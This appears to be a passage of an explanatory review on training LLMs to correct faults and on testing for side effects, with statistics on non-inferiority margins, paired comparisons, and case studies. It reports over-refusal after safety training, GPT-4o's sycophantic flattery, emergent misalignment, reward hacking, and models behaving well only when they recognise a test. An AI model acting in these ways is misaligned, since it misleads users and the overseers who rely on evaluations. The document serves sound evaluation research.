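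More complex methods tended to score higher, but they also tended to come later in the search, when the agents had already learned more. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Larger datasets generally didn't help either. The typical dataset had between 300 and 2,800 examples, depending on the fault, and the better methods used clearly more data only for power seeking. A developer should therefore add one term at a time and keep it only if a run without it does worse.

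### Correcting ten faults at once

Two longer searches each targeted ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once, one in GLM-4-32B and the other in Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, using Petri ratings as the score. Most behaviours were already close to safe, and an ordinary geometric mean would have fallen to zero if any one of them failed to improve. The researchers therefore calculated the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved.

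The best accepted methods scored 21.6% for GLM and 38.7% for Qwen. Other methods reached 48.0% and 54.4%, but the researchers rejected them because the models refused harmless requests more often. The Qwen model also became worse at mathematics. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for GLM and 84 of the 90 for Qwen.

The result depends heavily on how strict the limit on unjustified refusals is. On a scale from 1 (none) to 10, the untrained GLM model averaged 1.01 and the rejected model 1.87. Chen and colleagues allowed no measurable increase, but a developer willing to accept somewhat more refusals could have chosen a much safer model. The whole trade-off curve is therefore more useful than the one accepted score.

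### Changing only the data on a Claude checkpoint

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had some supervised training on alignment but lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To limit the compute needed for the search, Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The score again came from Petri and covered all ten faults, with limits on side effects.

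The agent tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. A small dataset can therefore greatly improve a capable model when the training method already works. This is consistent with the sycophancy experiment, where a 2-billion-parameter model learned little from SFT on any data, but it limits how far that result generalises.

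Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This comparison overstates the dataset's advantage, because production training has to cover far more than ten faults. The 65% is also the best of many attempts on the same kind of audit that guided the search, with no separate hidden benchmark like those in the experiments on small models.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of their corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The best recipe before such training may not be the best after it, so a developer who plans to do it should keep several good candidates and test them again when it ends.

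## Testing for harm to other behaviours

Correcting a fault may make the model worse at something else. Training shifts almost every output slightly, so a developer can only show that a particular behaviour has got worse by less than a stated amount.

### A stated limit on the loss

A finding of "no significant drop" on a benchmark may not rule out a large drop if the test is small. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to judge their own abilities, then checked whether the training had changed those abilities. Only 32 of 4,848 comparisons on single questions showed a significant change. The paper didn't treat the other 4,816 as proof of no change, because 32 attempts per question could miss small differences. It concluded only that the share of questions switching between solvable and unsolvable had risen by at most 2 to 3 percentage points beyond ordinary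 variation.

Statisticians have a standard test for such limits, the non-inferiority test. It starts from a margin $\Delta$, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The developer has to choose it before seeing the data. If $\hat d$ is the measured change in a score and SE is its standard error, the model passes when

$$\hat d - 1.96\,\text{SE} > -\Delta$$

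The whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above the largest acceptable loss. With a margin of 2 points, that means above −2, so an interval from −1.5 to −0.3 passes even though the drop is statistically significant. An interval from −5 to +3 fails because it extends below −2, even though the drop is not significant.

The margin depends on what the model is for. The developer of a coding assistant might accept a loss of 3 points in general knowledge but only 1 point in coding.

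### What a capability gate lets through

Chen and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their automated search. They rejected a model only if its 95% interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the base model's.

Suppose the base model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or 1.45 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. A trained model that scores 64.2% has an interval from 61.2% to 67.2%, which just touches the base model's. The gate therefore allows a fall of up to about 5.8 points, whereas an ordinary significance test on the difference would flag any fall above about 4.1 points.

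| Questions | Base model's interval at 70% | Largest fall that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63.6–76.4% | 13.2 points |
| 300 | 64.8–75.2% | 10.7 points |
| 1,000 | 67.2–72.8% | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 69.1–70.9% | 1.8 points |

Chen and colleagues used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, so that testing each method would take only minutes. They estimate that the gate rejects a model only if its score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and they acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

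The winning methods weakened some other abilities. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten faults, but IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points.

These falls are probably real. A fall of 10 points on 200 prompts is a net loss of 20 correct responses. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, that loss would be statistically significant unless the result had changed on more than about 105 of the prompts. Falls in all ten comparisons would also be very unlikely by chance, although the comparisons share five base models and one set of prompts. A search may favour such losses, because a method that reduces instruction following but raises the safety score ranks higher as long as it passes the gate.

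Using fewer questions makes a harmful model more likely to pass the gate and a harmless model more likely to fail a non-inferiority test. A developer who has to pass a non-inferiority test therefore has a reason to use more questions.

### Comparing answers question by question

The gate treats the two models' scores as if they came from different sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, the developer can instead count how many answers changed from right to wrong ($b$) and from wrong to right ($c$). *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the formulas for $n$ questions:

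$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, on a 1,000-question test, training turns 50 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct, so accuracy falls from 70% to 69%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points if the developer pairs the answers by question, and from −5.0 to +3.0 if not. If the whole interval must stay above −3 points, the model passes only with the paired comparison.

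Pairing reduces the standard error more when fewer answers change. In that study of fine-tuning across languages, paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. A targeted loss that works as intended should change few answers on unrelated tests, so pairing should help a lot.

The next table shows how many questions a test needs for an unharmed model to have an 80% chance of passing. It assumes 70% accuracy and, for the paired test, that 9% of answers change.

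| Margin | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33,000 | 7,100 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 1,800 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 780 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 280 |

The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, enough for a margin of 1 point with pairing but not without it.

Sampling several answers to each question also reduces noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that when question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of a single model's score. The total reduction cannot exceed two-thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Much of this variance cancels in a paired comparison, so repeated answers can help more there. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the error of a paired comparison at 4 points with one answer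 per question and 1 to 2 points when several answers are averaged.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested. Loops, for example, are more common at low temperatures, so the measured rate would be misleading.

Standard errors should account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that doing this made the standard error about three times as large. Tests for faults often have the same structure. A thousand prompts made from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 independent prompts, so the developer should calculate the confidence interval over templates rather than prompts.

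*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a procedure that often reports a change here can't be trusted to detect harm.

### Several training runs and a fair baseline

These intervals describe one trained model. Training again with a different random seed produces a different model, and more test questions can't remove that variation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single run can be 3 points above or below the recipe's average. The mean of five runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A developer who releases one model can test just that model, but anyone recommending a loss to others needs to test several runs.

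Testing many candidates raises the chance that a harmful one passes by luck. A model whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, but among 40 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The fresh test used after a search to guard against lucky scores should therefore measure harm too.

The developer has to measure harm, like benefits, against a comparison run without the targeted loss, because the data alone may have caused the harm. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tests a loss meant to stop tiny numerical differences from changing a model's choice of token. Ordinary SFT on the same kind of text already reduced those changes by 22%, so the paper compares the loss with SFT rather than with the model before fine-tuning.

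### What to measure for each fault

Training a model to avoid one fault can cause the opposite fault. The table lists opposites of the faults discussed so far, prompts that reveal them, and related faults to count.

| Fault | Opposite | Prompts that reveal the opposite | Related faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | Avoiding necessary repetition | Songs with a refrain, code with repeated commands | Circular reasoning, unfinished answers |
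| Overused phrases | Avoiding a phrase the user wants | Requests for that exact phrase | New overused phrases |
| Sycophancy | Needless disagreement | The user is right | Flattery, vague answers |
| Excess length | Answers that are too short | Problems with many necessary steps | Missing reasoning, wrong answers |
| Unsafe answers | Needless refusal | Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Evasive answers |
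| Unsupported claims | Needless "I don't know" | Questions the model used to answer correctly | False confidence |

Paech and colleagues tested whether the model could still use a banned phrase when asked, by requesting a 500-word story that used one exactly three times. For deception under pressure, one of the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study proposed including prompts in which the pressure favoured telling the truth.

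Tests of general ability should cover instruction following and the skills the product depends on, as well as knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' models, IFEval, which tests instruction following, revealed losses that MMLU, a knowledge test, didn't. Measuring diversity requires several answers to each prompt, since one answer can look normal even if the model now gives nearly the same answer every time.

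The list also includes whether a correction lasts through later training, which the *Jais 3* team measured for loops. In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model more aware that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every other check.

Each behaviour needs its own margin, and testing many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. It is therefore better to set strict limits on a few important behaviours and use the other tests to look for problems that need closer testing.

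### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that passed most of its tests but made the model worse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began a full rollback on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

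The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a flattering reply gets a primary reward 0.3 lower than an honest one, but a user rating 0.5 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply leads by 0.05. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, so training reinforces flattery even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

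OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The user trial couldn't replace such a test, because people may like being flattered.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no reward weights or sycophancy rates. It also doesn't include runs that remove one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. It is much clearer that the testing process failed. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

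### Reasoning lost in safety training

Safety training can greatly affect an ability that its examples don't cover. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, making five passes through 1,000 examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning.

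The table gives results for s1.1-32B. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and the last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

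DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, and GPQA scores also fell by about 15 points in each of two other models. SafeChain's harm to reasoning is less certain. On s1.1-32B, the drop on AIME is three problems out of 30, and only the drop on MATH-500 is statistically significant in an unpaired test. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the GPQA score fell by 1 point. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

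Huang and colleagues call the loss a safety tax and suggest that it may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because all three models came from the same base model and every run used SFT on safety examples alone, without an anchor or ordinary reasoning data. DirectRefusal also taught the models to stop reasoning early, which could explain much of the damage it caused. SafeChain had reported gains on some reasoning benchmarks, so the result may depend on the examples and settings.

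Later work treats the tax as something developers can reduce. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier attempts left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) begins with a short SFT stage, selects prompts of moderate difficulty and then trains with several verifiable rewards.

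*SAVeR²* defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance from the original model. By that definition, a measured fall of 0.1 points counts as a tax even if it is noise. A margin would make it easier to tell when a method has reduced the tax enough.

### Narrow training data with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the research that began when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code in 2025. The models became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. They could still refuse direct harmful requests, so testing only refusals might have missed the change.

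Later experiments produced the effect, called emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough. Such an adapter changes one weight matrix by the product of two lists of numbers:

$$\Delta W = u v^\top$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one LoRA adapter trains 8,192 parameters instead of 16.8 million, but restricting how many parameters can change doesn't guarantee a narrow change in behaviour.

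The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on training and test prompts, which may help explain why the effect spreads. Among strong runs, none of the learning schedules they tried reduced misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well.

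These experiments show that a developer can't tell which behaviours a correction will change from the topic of its training data. Tests should therefore include open-ended conversations on unrelated topics, especially when SFT examples might contain bad advice or faulty code. The experiments aren't evidence that correcting loops or sycophancy makes a model hostile, because they trained models to imitate bad examples, whereas a targeted loss usually pushes a model away from them. Researchers have also tried to prevent the broad change by adding a KL penalty, much like the anchor terms in targeted losses.

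### How well the main studies tested for harm

The table shows how strong the evidence about side effects is, not how large each improvement is. Controls are strong if another run used the same data or rewards with a different method. Tests are broad if they cover both general ability and the opposite fault. Independence is strong if a team that didn't develop the method tested it.

| Study and fault | Controls | Off-target tests | Independence |
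|---|---|---|---|
| Paech and colleagues, overused phrases | Strong: DPO on the same examples | Broad: knowledge, mathematics, writing, diversity, requested phrases | Weak: lead author also created two of the writing benchmarks |
| *Jais 3*, loops | Partial: before and after FTPO, no rival loss | Partial: persistence, and a benchmark gain for one model | Partial: new developer, but the detector used in training |
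| Lazaridis and colleagues, loops | Partial: weight edits and two stopping points | Partial: seven ability benchmarks | Strong: outside team, two detectors |
| Lai and colleagues, sycophancy | Strong: DPO and SimPO | Partial: ordinary dialogues, some correct suggestions | Weak: own tests, one expert rater |
| Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy | Strong: DPO with the same targets | Partial: MMLU, but only wrong suggestions | Strong: two other teams found limits |
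| Wang and colleagues (MPO), unusable responses | Strong: combinations of three losses | Partial: 13 text-only benchmarks | Weak: own tests |
| Liu and colleagues (GDPO), length and failing code | Strong: GRPO with the same rewards | Narrow: accuracy on similar tasks | Weak: own tests |
| Wei and colleagues, false answers | Strong: several reward schemes | Broad: mathematics and needless refusals | Weak: own tests |
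| Chen and colleagues, ten faults | Partial: untrained models and human ideas | Partial: three abilities, with a lenient gate | Weak: own tests, though hidden from the agents |
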